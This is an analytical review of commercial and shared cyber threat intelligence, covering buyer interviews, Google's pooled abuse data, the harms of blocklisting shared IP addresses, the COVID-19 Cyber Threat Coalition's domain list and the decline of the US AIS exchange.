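Between August and December 2019, the team interviewed 14 security professionals whose organisations bought threat intelligence. They worked in banks, government, infrastructure and other sectors, eleven in the Netherlands and three in Japan. The sample is small and excludes organisations that had decided not to buy, so the percentages are only indicative.

All 14 valued context, meaning information that helped them understand an alert and explain it to others. Eleven wanted material they could safely feed into automatic systems, which mostly meant few false alarms. One head of security operations complained that a paid source had "negative value" because analysts spent their time investigating alarms that were mostly false. An analyst at a bank said colleagues tended to ignore a group that emailed constantly but would probably look into a warning from one that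 wrote only twice a year.

Half of the interviewees mentioned coverage, by which they meant whether a vendor dealt with the kinds of threat their organisation faced. Researchers use the word to mean whether a vendor's list contains all the addresses used by the attackers behind those threats. Only three interviewees mentioned price.

Customers have good reason to focus on false alarms, because analysts have to investigate each one and can count them. One interviewee counted false alarms for each paid feed and used the results when renegotiating contracts. But a missed attack usually produces no alert, so a feed that was accurate but nearly empty would get a perfect score on this measure.

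Only six of the 14 organisations had set any criteria for judging their sources. A research manager described the usual method as "just a feeling of the analysts". A bank that had been dealing with an advanced attacker ran the most careful test in the interviews. It asked four vendors separately what they knew and compared their answers with its own observations. One vendor knew nothing, one was completely wrong and two were right. The bank repeated this a few times and then kept the two that had been right. This was a sensible way to create some ground truth, but it required a serious attack and a capable team.

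Egbers tested whether the usual measures of a report, including how many indicators it contains, how early they appear and how many are unique, predict how readers rate it. At an organisation that subscribed to five vendors, between 50 and 100 people gave 623 ratings over four months in 2020. The few correlations Egbers found changed with the dates chosen, and a statistical model could not predict the ratings. In interviews, readers said they wanted depth and context, and one gave higher ratings to a report "if it takes work out of my hands". A software fault had lost some ratings, particularly from people who spent a long time reading, so the study could have missed weak relationships. Still, the result is consistent with what the 14 professionals had said.

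### Lemons or silver bullets?

Customers who cannot judge quality may eventually drive good products out of a market. The economist George Akerlof described how this happens with used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad one) and the buyer does not. Suppose half of all vendors sell feeds worth $400,000 a year to a customer and the other half sell feeds worth $100,000. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $250,000. If a good feed costs $300,000 to produce, its vendor loses money and leaves the market. Customers then realise that only poor feeds remain, and the price falls to $100,000.

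Bouwman and colleagues see signs of such a market in threat intelligence, because vendors know how they collect their data, while customers described judging those methods as "mostly guesswork". In *Commercial threat intelligence*, a summary for practitioners, Bouwman (2020) recommends that vendors disclose how they collect data and what it can reasonably cover.

This remedy works only if the vendors know how good their products are. Grigg (2008) argues in *The Market for Silver Bullets* that sellers of security are often as ignorant as buyers. His example is a burglar alarm, whose owner can check that it beeps but not that it prevents burglaries, because real burglars look for gaps the test did not cover.

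Grigg expresses the value of a security product as Cp(S + s − sS), where C is the cost of an attack, p is its probability, and S and s are the shares by which the product reduces the cost and the probability, respectively. If an attack would cost $2 million and has a 10 per cent chance of happening this year, the expected loss is $200,000. A product that reduced the cost by 20 per cent and the probability by 30 per cent would be worth 44 per cent of that, or $88,000. But neither the buyer nor the seller knows S or s, so Grigg predicts that people will follow the crowd and buy whatever is considered best practice. Bouwman and colleagues similarly observe that a market leader is a safe choice for a manager who may have to defend the purchase.

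Evidence that buyers know little does not settle which theory is right. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) discusses a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The post acknowledges that this result fits both theories.

The market for removing phishing sites provides better evidence about sellers. Banks pay companies to find and take down websites that imitate them. Tyler Moore persuaded two of the larger companies to share their lists of these sites with him. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, the company under contract did not know about more than a third of the pages that imitated banks. Bouwman and colleagues point out that each company had believed its coverage was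 strong until the lists were compared. Moore and Richard Clayton found that a phishing site stayed up about five days longer when the responsible company was unaware of it, and about two days longer when the company found out late, CircleID (2008) reported.

Both theories probably apply to threat intelligence, but to different aspects of it. Vendors know their methods and where their equipment is, and could tell customers about both. They probably don't know what share of an attacker's servers they have found. To learn more, they would have to compare their data with competitors' data, as the two phishing companies did through Moore.

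### Are the reports worth more than the lists?

Indicators are only part of what vendors of paid intelligence sell. Ten of the 14 interviewees said they received reports, as many as said they received indicators, and some considered other services more important than the indicators. About a third used threat intelligence for business decisions, such as which security investments to make. Low coverage also matters less for a report on attackers' methods than for a block list, because an analyst who has seen a technique used at one company can describe it to hundreds of others, even if the vendor never finds the rest of the attacker's servers.

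*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* did not include paid feeds, so it shows that public reports are useful but not whether the paid versions are worth their price. It contrasts the 29.6 per cent coverage of leading vendors' public reports with the 2.5 to 4.0 per cent overlap between the two paid vendors, and concludes that paid feeds would probably add little. However, coverage and overlap measure different things, and low overlap does not mean that a second vendor would add little.

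Reports share some of the problems of lists. When Egbers used Roth's table to match attackers' names across the five vendors, few names appeared at more than one. Either the table was incomplete or the vendors mostly wrote about different attackers. The practitioner's critique *What's wrong with Cyber Threat Intelligence* complains that vendors rarely explain how they reached an assessment and that some reports are closer to marketing. One interviewee warned that an American vendor would never report on American spying. The bank's experience with four vendors shows that an analysis can also be wrong, and most customers would have had no way to notice.

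The reply explains why customers keep paying even though the lists overlap little. But its main evidence is that readers like the reports, which does not show that the reports are good.

### Why the gaps persisted

Each vendor sees attacks mainly through the equipment in its own clients' networks, so an attacker who uses different servers for different victims will leave different traces with each vendor. The long delays between the vendors fit this explanation, because two companies watching the same networks would often have noticed the same server within days. Combining the two views is difficult because vendors would have to exchange sensitive observations even to establish whether two names refer to the same attacker, as Roa and colleagues point out. Commercial interests, customers' privacy or national security rules may prevent that exchange.

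Vendors' secrecy about their methods kept customers from seeing the gaps. Secrecy makes detection harder to evade, but it also makes vendors difficult to compare, as do licences that forbid customers to share the data. The two vendors had sold intelligence on the same attackers for years before an intern compared their lists, and the organisation that paid for both had never checked the overlap.

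Vendors had little reason to improve their coverage because their customers had little analyst time. A team that can investigate only a few alerts a day will prefer a short, well-explained list to a long one that catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so a vendor that doubled both its coverage and its false alarms could lose customers.

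## How far abuse data from one Google service protected another

The commercial vendors kept most of their findings from each other, so comparing their lists could not show how much unrestricted sharing would achieve. Google could better test this because it ran several services that criminals abused in different ways and could pool their data without negotiating with anyone. In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues (2016) pooled data from six Google services and estimated that the average service could have blocked 14 per cent of its abusive traffic by using the others' data. However, most of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic, so blocking them outright would have shut out many innocent users.

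One reason to expect more protection across services was that criminals could pay $10 to $180 per thousand hijacked computers to have their software installed, and several groups could use the same machine. If criminals had put each machine to every possible use, a spam sender's address would often have been useful to a service fighting fake accounts.

### How the researchers pooled the data

Privacy restrictions limited the data to 7 to 21 April 2015. Thomas and colleagues used Google's own reports because exchanges between companies, such as Facebook ThreatExchange, were still new and invitation-only.

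Each service defined abuse differently. Gmail reported servers that sent spam, the account system reported addresses that registered accounts automatically, and YouTube reported fake "likes" and subscriptions. Another list covered spam comments on YouTube, Blogger and Google+. Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites, reported servers that hosted malicious software. ReCaptcha, which uses small puzzles (CAPTCHAs) to check that visitors are human, reported addresses that failed at least half of their attempts. This last list is the weakest evidence of abuse, since people fail these puzzles too. The researchers treated every service's reports as correct, as members of a real exchange would have to.

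Emails, accounts and web pages can't be matched with one another, so the researchers reduced each report to the internet address behind it. They recorded how much traffic each address sent to each service per day, and what share of it the service judged abusive. The resulting list contained 45 million addresses, about eight million of them active on any one day.

For each pair of services, they calculated what share of the first service's abusive addresses the second had also reported that day, and how much of the first service's abuse came from those shared addresses. Suppose YouTube receives 1,000 fake likes from 100 addresses, and Gmail reports six of those addresses for spam that day. If the six sent 140 of the fake likes, the overlap is 6 per cent of addresses and 14 per cent of abuse.

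The researchers measured legitimate traffic in two ways. They calculated the share of an address's activity that the reporting service had not flagged. They also used logs of visits by hundreds of millions of signed-in users, with identities obscured, to estimate how many devices used each address and how many legitimate visits a block would have stopped.

### What the other services would have caught

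On a typical day, only 6 per cent of abusive addresses attacked two or more services, but these were unusually busy and sent between 5 and 43 per cent of the abuse at each service. The table gives the most useful single list for each kind of abuse. The last column counts only addresses where more than 90 per cent of the activity on that list was abusive.

| Abuse to be blocked | Addresses reported | Most useful other list | Share of abuse covered | Share covered by mostly abusive addresses |
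|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail spam | 19.8 million | Failed CAPTCHAs | 5% | 2% |
| Failed CAPTCHAs | 14.9 million | Gmail spam | 13% | 10% |
| Fake YouTube likes and subscriptions | 5.9 million | Comment spam | 10% | 3% |
| Comment spam | 4.2 million | Fake YouTube likes and subscriptions | 14% | 1% |
| Fake accounts | 1.6 million | Failed CAPTCHAs | 43% | 10% |
| Malicious web hosting | 49,000 | Gmail spam | 7% | 2% |

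(The paper's introduction gives 13 per cent for Gmail spam, but its detailed results show 5 per cent.)

The paper does not explain how the 14 per cent average was calculated. The simple average of the fourth column is 15 per cent, and combining all five other lists could only raise it, so 14 per cent is best read as approximate. The average also depends heavily on the result for fake accounts. Google used CAPTCHAs in account registration, so a program that registers accounts in bulk will often fail them, and the CAPTCHA and fake-account lists partly record the same attack. If the account system had relied on its next best list, comment spam, it would have caught 15 per cent of fake accounts instead of 43, and the average would have been about 11 per cent.

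Even these figures probably overstate the benefit of sharing. The researchers recorded the day of each report but not the hour, so an address counts as a match even if it was used against YouTube in the morning and Gmail noticed it only in the afternoon. Some of the abuse would have ended before a warning could arrive.

Restricting the lists to mostly abusive addresses reduces the average to about 5 per cent. A service might still do this because of who uses the addresses.

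### Why one address can serve a thousand people

IPv4, the older and still widespread version of the internet's addressing system, has only 4.3 billion addresses, far too few for every device, so a home router lets a whole household share one. Many internet providers add a second layer of sharing, carrier-grade network address translation, which puts hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. Giotsas and Fayed (2025) point out in *One IP address, many users* that the customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. Company gateways and privacy services also put many people behind one address.

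Suppose 1,000 people share an address and two of them are abusive. The two abusers each post 4,500 spam comments a day, and the other 998 people each post one legitimate comment. The service receives 9,998 comments a day from the address, and 90 per cent of them are spam. Judged by its traffic, the address looks mostly abusive, but 99.8 per cent of the people a block would affect have done nothing wrong.

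Sharing the address with a second service makes matters worse if 400 of the innocent customers use that service and the two abusers do not, because a block there shuts out 400 people and stops no abuse. If the provider then moves the abusers to a different address, the original block no longer protects even the first service, but it still locks out the other 998 customers.

In Google's data, two thirds of all addresses served at least two signed-in devices within a day, and 21 per cent served at least five. Of the abusive addresses, 62 per cent also carried legitimate traffic. The busiest one per cent of abusive addresses sent between 48 and 82 per cent of the abuse at each service, which would make them the obvious ones to block, but they were more likely than the rest to carry legitimate traffic too.

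The remaining 38 per cent may not have been safe to block either, because Thomas and colleagues judged an address by its activity at the service that reported it. An address that sends only spam to Gmail may also be used by a family that watches YouTube. In *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior*, Li and Freeman (2020) counted all logged-in Facebook users and found that only 3.4 per cent of the IPv4 addresses with an abusive account had no legitimate users on the same day, while 73 per cent had more than ten. The populations differ, since Google's list included mail servers that nobody browses from, but the gap suggests that 38 per cent overestimates the share that was safe to block.

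### What blocking would have cost

Thomas and colleagues estimated that blocking every address on another service's list would have stopped between 6 and 16 per cent of legitimate new accounts, depending on the list. These figures are upper bounds, because some accounts counted as legitimate may have been abuse that Google had not detected. Limiting the blocks to mostly abusive addresses did not solve the problem. Few companies would block one in ten legitimate new accounts to stop a minority of the fake ones.

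Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, looked for the same harm in 151 public blocklists over two periods totalling 83 days in 2019 and 2020. They used the file-sharing network BitTorrent to count the people behind an address. Their software contacted every BitTorrent program it had seen there, and if two or more replied at once with different identifiers, several people were probably sharing the address. The lists contained 29,700 shared addresses, one with at least 78 users, and 22,700 addresses in ranges that providers reassign about once a day. Some of the shared or reassigned addresses stayed listed for all 44 days of the longer observation period.

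Most cases were milder. The researchers detected only two users behind each of 69 per cent of the shared addresses, and the lists dropped more than three quarters of the reassigned addresses within two days. But the method misses anyone who does not use BitTorrent, so the true user counts are higher, perhaps much higher. The harm also depends on how recipients use a list, and 59 per cent of the 65 network operators the team surveyed used blocklists to block traffic directly.

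More recently, Giotsas and Fayed found that customers of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, restricted traffic from carrier-shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses. Yet on average, a smaller share of the carrier-shared traffic came from automated programs (7 per cent, against 13 per cent).

Instead of blocking an address it has been warned about, a service can ask the visitor to solve a puzzle, or use the warning as one of many signals in a program that scores each login or comment. Thomas and colleagues recommend the second option and think new services with immature defences would gain most. The advice is sensible, but they did not test how much abuse it would catch, so the 14 per cent should not be taken as the result of a working system.

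### Would separate companies do better?

One company owned all six services, so no competitor could exploit the data and no contract between firms restricted it. Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro (2018) list confidentiality, trust, liability and competition among the reasons organisations withhold their attack data in *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*. None of these can explain why Google's services helped each other so little. The result therefore measures the technical limit on how much shared abuse data can help, at least for services as different as email and video.

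Two email providers might do better than Gmail and YouTube did, because the same spammers have reason to attack both. Melis and colleagues tested sharing between similar observers, using firewall logs that organisations had volunteered to DShield, a public exchange, in May 2015. They studied 70 organisations at a time, and each tried to predict which blocks of addresses would attack it the next day. Pooling the logs nearly doubled correct predictions but multiplied false ones by five to fifty. A score that combines missed attacks and false alarms, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.26 without sharing to 0.14 with it. The false alarms are somewhat exaggerated, since predicting an attacker who was merely inactive that day counted as one.

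Choosing partners carefully reduced this problem. *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2015) reported that the number of attackers two organisations had in common was a good predictor of how much they would gain from sharing, and that sharing data on only those attackers was almost as useful as sharing everything. When Melis and colleagues reproduced the method with the best 3 per cent of pairs, correct and false predictions each rose by about 13 per cent. Sharing between similar targets can therefore catch more than sharing between Google's services did, but the large gains came with a large increase in false alarms.

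### What has changed since 2015

The data is more than eleven years old, and more people now share IPv4 addresses. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, looked for addresses whose traffic rises and falls as smoothly as a crowd's. In their tests, an address needed at least 50 to 100 subscribers to show this pattern. At a large company that delivers web content worldwide, such addresses sent 36 per cent of IPv4 requests in January 2024 and 45 per cent in October 2025. In Somalia the figure was 97 per cent in July 2025. Blocking an IPv4 address today is therefore likely to hurt more people than it did in 2015, particularly in countries that came late to the internet.

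The Google study excluded traffic over IPv6, the newer system that has enough addresses for everyone. IPv6 carried about 6 per cent of signed-in traffic at the time, but by 28 March 2026 half of Google's users were connecting over it, according to Ford (2026). Li and Freeman found that 95 per cent of IPv6 addresses had a single Facebook user in a day, and that 63 per cent of IPv6 addresses with an abusive account had no legitimate users.

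This makes blocking more precise, but it still misses most abusive accounts. Li and Freeman simulated acting against IPv6 addresses where at least a tenth of the previous day's accounts had been abusive. This would have affected 0.01 per cent of legitimate users and caught 13 per cent of abusive accounts, even though Facebook was using its own data on its own service. Facebook removed most abusive accounts within a day, which left few to catch at the same address the next day.

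The false-positive figures from 2015 are therefore probably too low for IPv4 today and too high for IPv6. The 14 per cent figure could have risen or fallen, because it also depends on how criminals now divide their work.

### Why the services could not protect each other

Attackers specialised by target. Networks in the United States hosted 41 per cent of the malicious web pages, Indian networks created the most fake accounts, and fake YouTube engagement came disproportionately from Russia. The addresses that registered fake accounts on a given day produced only 3 per cent of that day's spam comments and 2 per cent of its fake likes and subscriptions, even though this abuse required a Google account. One likely reason is that some criminals create accounts and sell them to others, which fits the description of the underground economy as a "loose federation of specialists" in *Framing Dependencies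 Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015). Another likely reason is that criminals store accounts for more than a day before using them, in which case the same-day comparison would miss some reuse of addresses.

The other cause, which would have affected a longer comparison, is that an internet address does not reliably identify a person. Many people can share an address, which produces the false positives, and abusers can escape a list by switching addresses. Devices that contacted Google every day used an average of 20 addresses in two weeks, and two thirds of abusive addresses were active for only one day. Reassignment by internet providers was only part of the reason. Outside email and web hosting, even among addresses that stayed with the same customer, attackers used 72 to 80 per cent for only one day.

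## What a volunteer exchange added during the COVID-19 pandemic

Unlike Google's six services, which belonged to one company and faced different kinds of abuse, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition brought together thousands of volunteers from competing organisations, who pooled what they knew about one kind of threat and gave the results away. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) tracked the coalition's list of malicious domain names from March to July 2020. The list contained few false positives, but it mostly repeated what security companies already knew, and soon only 1.4 to 3.6 per cent of its domains concerned the pandemic. Those pandemic-related domains were much more likely than the rest to be new to some existing defences.

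### Who joined and who contributed

Joshua Saxe, chief scientist at the security company Sophos, opened a group chat on 19 March 2020 and invited people to join on Twitter. The group had 1,500 members within a week and more than 4,000 within three months, from security vendors, hospitals, banks, police forces and other organisations. According to TechTarget's *Volunteers join forces to tackle COVID-19 security threats*, a steering committee of 25 volunteers ran the group, and vendors donated about $100,000 worth of tools a month.

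Companies that exchange threat data usually require every member to contribute, because the data is expensive to gather and nobody wants to supply competitors for free. The Cyber Threat Coalition dropped this rule and let anyone download its list. By May, it reported downloads from more than 60,000 internet addresses. Xu (2020), in *How the Cyber Threat Coalition Fights Pandemic-Inspired Cybercrime*, named the Cleveland Clinic and Denver Health among the users.

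Members submitted domains through a group on AlienVault Open Threat Exchange, a free sharing platform. The group admitted 738 people, but only 47 submitted anything, and ten of them made 90 per cent of the contributions. The two most active worked on a fixed schedule and drew on lists of newly registered domains and public records of website certificates. Sophos AI's *lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020), the founder's account, reports hundreds of submitters. The count of 47 is more reliable because it comes from the platform's records, although it leaves out anyone who only posted in the chat.

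Only 1.23 per cent of the domains on the list came from members' submissions to the AlienVault group. Security companies, including Symantec, Microsoft, Cofense and others that asked to remain anonymous, supplied far more.

### How the coalition checked submissions

At first, volunteers checked each domain by hand. In April the coalition switched to software that looked up every submission in VirusTotal, which had 84 scanners for web addresses. If at least ten scanners called a domain malicious, it went on the list. If fewer than four did, the software discarded it as clean. Anything in between needed a volunteer's judgement, and Bouwman and colleagues think that the small team probably couldn't keep up. (Krebs on Security (2020) gave the range for manual checks as five to nine.)

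The rule required detections from ten of the 84 scanners, but most of the scanners rarely flagged anything. Only 23 recognised more than 5 per cent of the domains on the list, and no domain had more than 27 detections. The rule therefore required detections from nearly half of the scanners that contributed much.

Suppose a member discovers a new website that takes payment for face masks and never delivers them. She submits the domain, but the software discards it because only two scanners have flagged it. A week later, ten scanners have flagged it. If somebody submits it again, it will go on the list, but the companies that run those ten scanners will already be protecting their customers, and the site will have had a week to collect money.

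Bouwman and colleagues point out that this rule conflicted with the coalition's purpose, which was to supplement existing defences. If the scanners learned to recognise a new threat, the list added little, and if they didn't, the rule kept the threat off the list. This is slightly too pessimistic, because no scanner recognised everything, and a list of domains that any ten had flagged could still help customers of the other 74. But the list could only pass on threats that scanners had already found.

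### What the rule kept out

About 5.14 per cent of the domains that members submitted to the AlienVault group reached the list. Many of the others probably deserved rejection, since a newly registered domain with "covid" in its name may belong to a charity or a local clinic. To see how the rule affected pandemic-related threats, the researchers searched a large record of internet lookups for domains containing any of 370 related keywords, including common misspellings, and found about three million. At least one scanner had flagged 188,305 of these, but 162,406 of those were flagged by Fortinet's scanner and no other. Another 5,767 had between four and ten detections, and 610 met the threshold of ten. The coalition's list contained 535 of the 610.

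A threshold of four would therefore have let in roughly ten times as many of these domains. Nobody knows how many of the additional domains were harmful, because the scanners' verdicts were the only evidence against them.

Studies of other threats show that agreement rules exclude some real attacks. *Canary in Twitter Mine* (2023) describes a system that collects phishing reports from Twitter users. Of the web addresses it gathered, 2,635 (7.44 per cent) were real phishing sites that VirusTotal still missed at least a week later. In *Clues in Tweets* (2022), a study of spam text messages, one user complained about a fake HSBC page 564 days before VirusTotal first scanned and detected it.

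The rule kept false positives low. In May 2020, the researchers visited 250 domains within four hours of their appearance on the list and judged three of them, or 1 per cent, to be legitimate. They did the same with 250 domains from a pandemic-related list published by DomainTools. Pandemic-related abuse made up 6 per cent of that sample, against 2 per cent of the first, but 13 per cent of its domains were legitimate, including that of a welding supplier in Wuhan.

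The 1 per cent figure is low partly because few domains could still be inspected. Of the coalition's 250 domains, 71 per cent were already unavailable. Only 29 had content that the researchers could classify as abusive or legitimate, and three of those, about 10 per cent, were legitimate. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but Google Safe Browsing was more likely to have flagged the domains on the list that more scanners had flagged, which supports the view that false positives were uncommon.

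The organisers could relax the rule without giving up on quality. *A New Dataset and Methodology for Malicious URL Classification* (2025) found that a simple majority vote among vendors would have labelled every web address in its data harmless. It instead scored each vendor by its record, and labelled an address malicious only if at least two high-quality vendors flagged it and the combined score passed a threshold. The coalition did something similar for a few trusted sources. The organisers lowered the threshold for Cofense's reports, which had been failing the check because too few scanners recognised them.

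### How the list drifted

On 12 April, the coalition cleared the list and started again as it moved to automated checking. Up to 73 per cent of the old list had been related to the pandemic, but afterwards the share stayed between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent. By July, the list had included 46,832 domains in total, of which 1,229 (2.6 per cent) contained a pandemic-related keyword. More domains than that contained "whatsapp". Most of the list was ordinary phishing, which other services were already fighting.

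These shares are minimums, because keyword matching would miss a domain with an ordinary name that hosted a fake vaccine shop or appeared in an email about the virus. But manual inspection also found little pandemic-related abuse, so the keyword method probably doesn't explain the low shares. They conflict with what the coalition's spokesman told Xu in June, which was that the coalition filtered incoming data for pandemic-related items.

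Bouwman and colleagues mainly blame the VirusTotal rule, and the timing supports them, but the companies' bulk feeds may matter more. If the coalition had accepted four detections instead of ten only for domains with pandemic-related keywords, it would have added at most about 5,800 of them, and their share of the list would have risen to about 13 per cent. The list would still have been mostly generic abuse, because companies were sending so much of it. The coalition needed to filter by topic as well as by quality to stay on its subject.

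### How much of the list was new

To measure what the list added, the researchers recorded when each domain first appeared on it and whether someone else had already acted against the domain. That action could be a suspension by a registry or registrar (the companies that manage and sell domain names) or a flag from Google Safe Browsing, which makes major browsers display a warning.

| | Whole list | Pandemic-related domains |
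|---|---|---|
| Domains | 46,832 | 1,229 |
| Others had acted before the listing | 58.4% | 25.1% |
| Others acted later or not at all | 41.6% | 74.9% |
| Number in the row above (approximate) | 19,500 | 920 |

A pandemic-related domain was much more likely to add protection than one from the generic feeds, but there were so few that they made up only about 920 of the 19,500 domains on which the list was ahead. The generic feeds supplied most of the additional protection.

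The list's advantage was that it included many domains Google did not flag. Google flagged 60.6 per cent of the whole list but only 24.6 per cent of the pandemic-related domains. One likely reason is that Google looks for phishing and malicious or unwanted software, while many pandemic scams were shops selling dubious goods. When Google did flag a domain, it did so before the coalition in 96.3 per cent of cases, and in 98.0 per cent of pandemic-related ones.

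The 25.1 per cent figure is less certain than it appears. Of the 1,229 pandemic-related domains, 474 were on the list only before the April reset. They had not passed the automated check, so some may have been harmless. The researchers also began recording Google's warnings only on 17 April, so they would have missed any that Google had already withdrawn. But even if none of these 474 domains added anything, the coalition was still ahead on at least 59 per cent of the remaining 755, well above the 41.6 per cent for the whole list.

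The result reverses when the list is compared with the domains blocked by Quad9, a free service that refuses to connect users to malicious domains and combines data from at least 18 providers. Before Quad9 adopted the coalition's list on 6 May, the share of the list that it blocked had fallen as low as 30 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for pandemic-related domains. After 6 May it blocked almost everything on the list. The generic domains were therefore more likely to be new to Quad9's users. Whether an item adds anything depends on what the recipient already has, so the 74.9 per cent applies only to defenders who relied on Google, registries and registrars.

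### Did it prevent any harm?

According to the founder's account, the list led to more than ten million blocked connections at Quad9. This shows that people used the list, but it doesn't measure how many of them would otherwise have lost money or data, because one infected computer can try the same domain thousands of times and Quad9 was already blocking part of the list. Nobody compared similar organisations with and without the list, which would have been necessary to estimate the harm prevented.

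The study may also have missed benefits. The coalition published weekly advisories and brought together people who could ask each other for help, for example with getting a website taken down. Bouwman and colleagues did not analyse the chat because the coalition's code of conduct restricted what they could use, and they could not see private messages.

### The researchers' three lessons

Bouwman and colleagues' first lesson is that a larger community does not automatically pool more information. The organisers kept recruiting, but most members only read. Openness may even have discouraged some contributions, since members could not know who would see sensitive data or sell it. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) makes this plausible, since 17 of the 18 practitioners it surveyed, all of whom routinely produce and share threat intelligence, named the risk of exposing sensitive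 information as a challenge.

They also conclude that an open community needs a way to check contributions that can keep up with their number without discarding new information. They suggest letting members do the checking, as on PhishTank, where volunteers report suspected phishing pages and vote on one another's reports. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, compared four weeks of PhishTank's reports from 2007 with those of a company whose own staff checked each page. Excluding one large gang's sites, PhishTank had 2,585 phishing pages that the company lacked, so voting did let new information through.

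But voting was slow. PhishTank received reports about 11 minutes before the company on average, but took 16 hours longer to confirm them. Its users also made mistakes, and once voted that eBay's main website was a phishing page. A criminal could also register many accounts and vote with them. Crowd voting would therefore have suited the coalition only if it could accept delays and some manipulation. On 11 June, when most members had already stopped taking part, the coalition introduced a chat program for members to check domains.

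The last of the three lessons, that existing defences adapt well to new threats, is the least convincing. Those defences usually acted before the coalition when they acted at all, but registries and registrars suspended only 30.8 per cent of the listed domains for which the researchers had registration data, and 8.3 per cent of those with country endings such as .ru. Bouwman and colleagues also offer a reading that fits the evidence better, which is that the coalition was competing with specialists once it had drifted into general phishing.

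### Why the coalition added less than it could have

Under the coalition's check, a domain was more likely to be listed if more companies already knew about it, so the check removed new threats along with harmless sites. The coalition had no independent way to tell the two apart, and its few volunteer reviewers could not investigate thousands of domains a day.

The community's own contribution depended on a handful of people, a common pattern. Two organisations supplied 62 per cent of PhishTank's submissions, and *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) found that a few authors dominated the malware-detection rules in 1,853 public collections, most of which were duplicates. A few active contributors can sustain an exchange, but its output then reflects their methods and continues only while they have spare time. The coalition's activity peaked after about ten days and had almost stopped by July.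 Participation also declined in a US government exchange that did not rely on volunteers.

The list drifted from the pandemic because the coalition accepted bulk feeds without enforcing its narrow purpose. Concentration among members doesn't explain the drift, because members supplied so little of the list. While the coalition focused on the pandemic, it looked for scams that Google's warnings often didn't cover, but as a general phishing list it usually lagged behind Google.

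## How the US government's automated exchange lost its contributors

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched in 2016, lost about two thirds of its members between 2020 and 2024, even though it had a government budget, paid staff and a law that shielded its members from lawsuits. The COVID-19 coalition, which had almost stopped within four months, relied on volunteers' spare time. The number of indicators AIS distributed fell by 93 per cent in two years and then climbed back above ten million, and a single contributor accounted for most of the change each time.

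The figures come mainly from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's internal watchdog. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of DHS that runs AIS.

### How an indicator reaches the members

AIS is open to federal agencies, state and local governments, companies, ISACs, and foreign governments and companies, and participants don't have to contribute anything. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), an organisation joins by signing an agreement, setting up a server that communicates with AIS, and connecting that server to its own security equipment.

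The service keeps its items in three collections. Government departments and agencies that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the federal collection. All members, but no one else, can use the public collection. Non-federal organisations that sign a separate collaboration agreement can also use a third collection, which held only 6,151 items in 2024.

Suppose a water company discovers that malicious software on its network is taking commands from an internet address. The company's server sends the address to AIS in the standard format for threat data. An automated check looks for personal information, such as an employee's name, and passes anything doubtful to a CISA analyst, who removes it unless it directly concerns the threat. CISA hides the company's identity and adds a score based on whether other sources corroborate the report. AIS then sends the address to the other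 members' servers, and each member decides whether to block, monitor or ignore it.

CISA introduced the score in 2022. AIS still distributes uncorroborated addresses and lets recipients decide whether to use them, so the score, unlike the coalition's rule, does not exclude new threats.

### Two contributors and two swings

| Year | Items shared | Federal members | Other members | All members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
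| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 33 | 155 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 33 | 219 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 45 | 223 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 52 | 252 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 21 | 129 | 150 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 18 | 117 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 17 | 71 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 18 | 87 | 105 |

(The items include "defensive measures", such as a rule for blocking an attack, as well as indicators.)

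The 2022 collapse happened because one federal agency, which had shared about nine million items, stopped sharing. The inspector general did not name the agency. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, it had "unspecified security concerns" about transferring information from its own system to AIS.

FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* gives figures for the federal collection alone, which shrank from 9,484,158 items in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022. This drop accounts for more than 99 per cent of the total decline. The other two collections together held about 404,000 items in 2021 and 396,000 in 2022. Companies had no access to the federal collection, so its decline probably made little difference to what they received.

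The recovery in 2024 came from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year and passed on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. Removing its share gives a rough idea of what AIS would have distributed without it:

| Collection | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 without the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 513,915 | 4,955,678 | about 545,000 |
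| Federal | 524,899 | 5,319,753 | about 904,000 |
| Collaboration agreement | 13,782 | 6,151 | 6,151 |
| Total | 1,052,596 | 10,281,582 | about 1.5 million |

Without the platform, the total would have grown by about 40 per cent in 2024 instead of almost tenfold, and the public collection would have grown by about 6 per cent.

Even with the platform, the recovery was smaller than the totals suggest, because AIS seems to count an item once for each collection it enters. The platform accounted for about 4.4 million items in each of the two main collections, probably the same ones in both. CISA also told the inspector general that federal members could get everything shared in 2024. If this means the federal collection included the whole public one, AIS distributed about 5.3 million different items that year, or 0.9 million without the platform. Little was counted twice in 2021, because nearly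 everything was in the federal collection alone. By this estimate, AIS's volume in 2024 was only a little over half of its 2021 volume.

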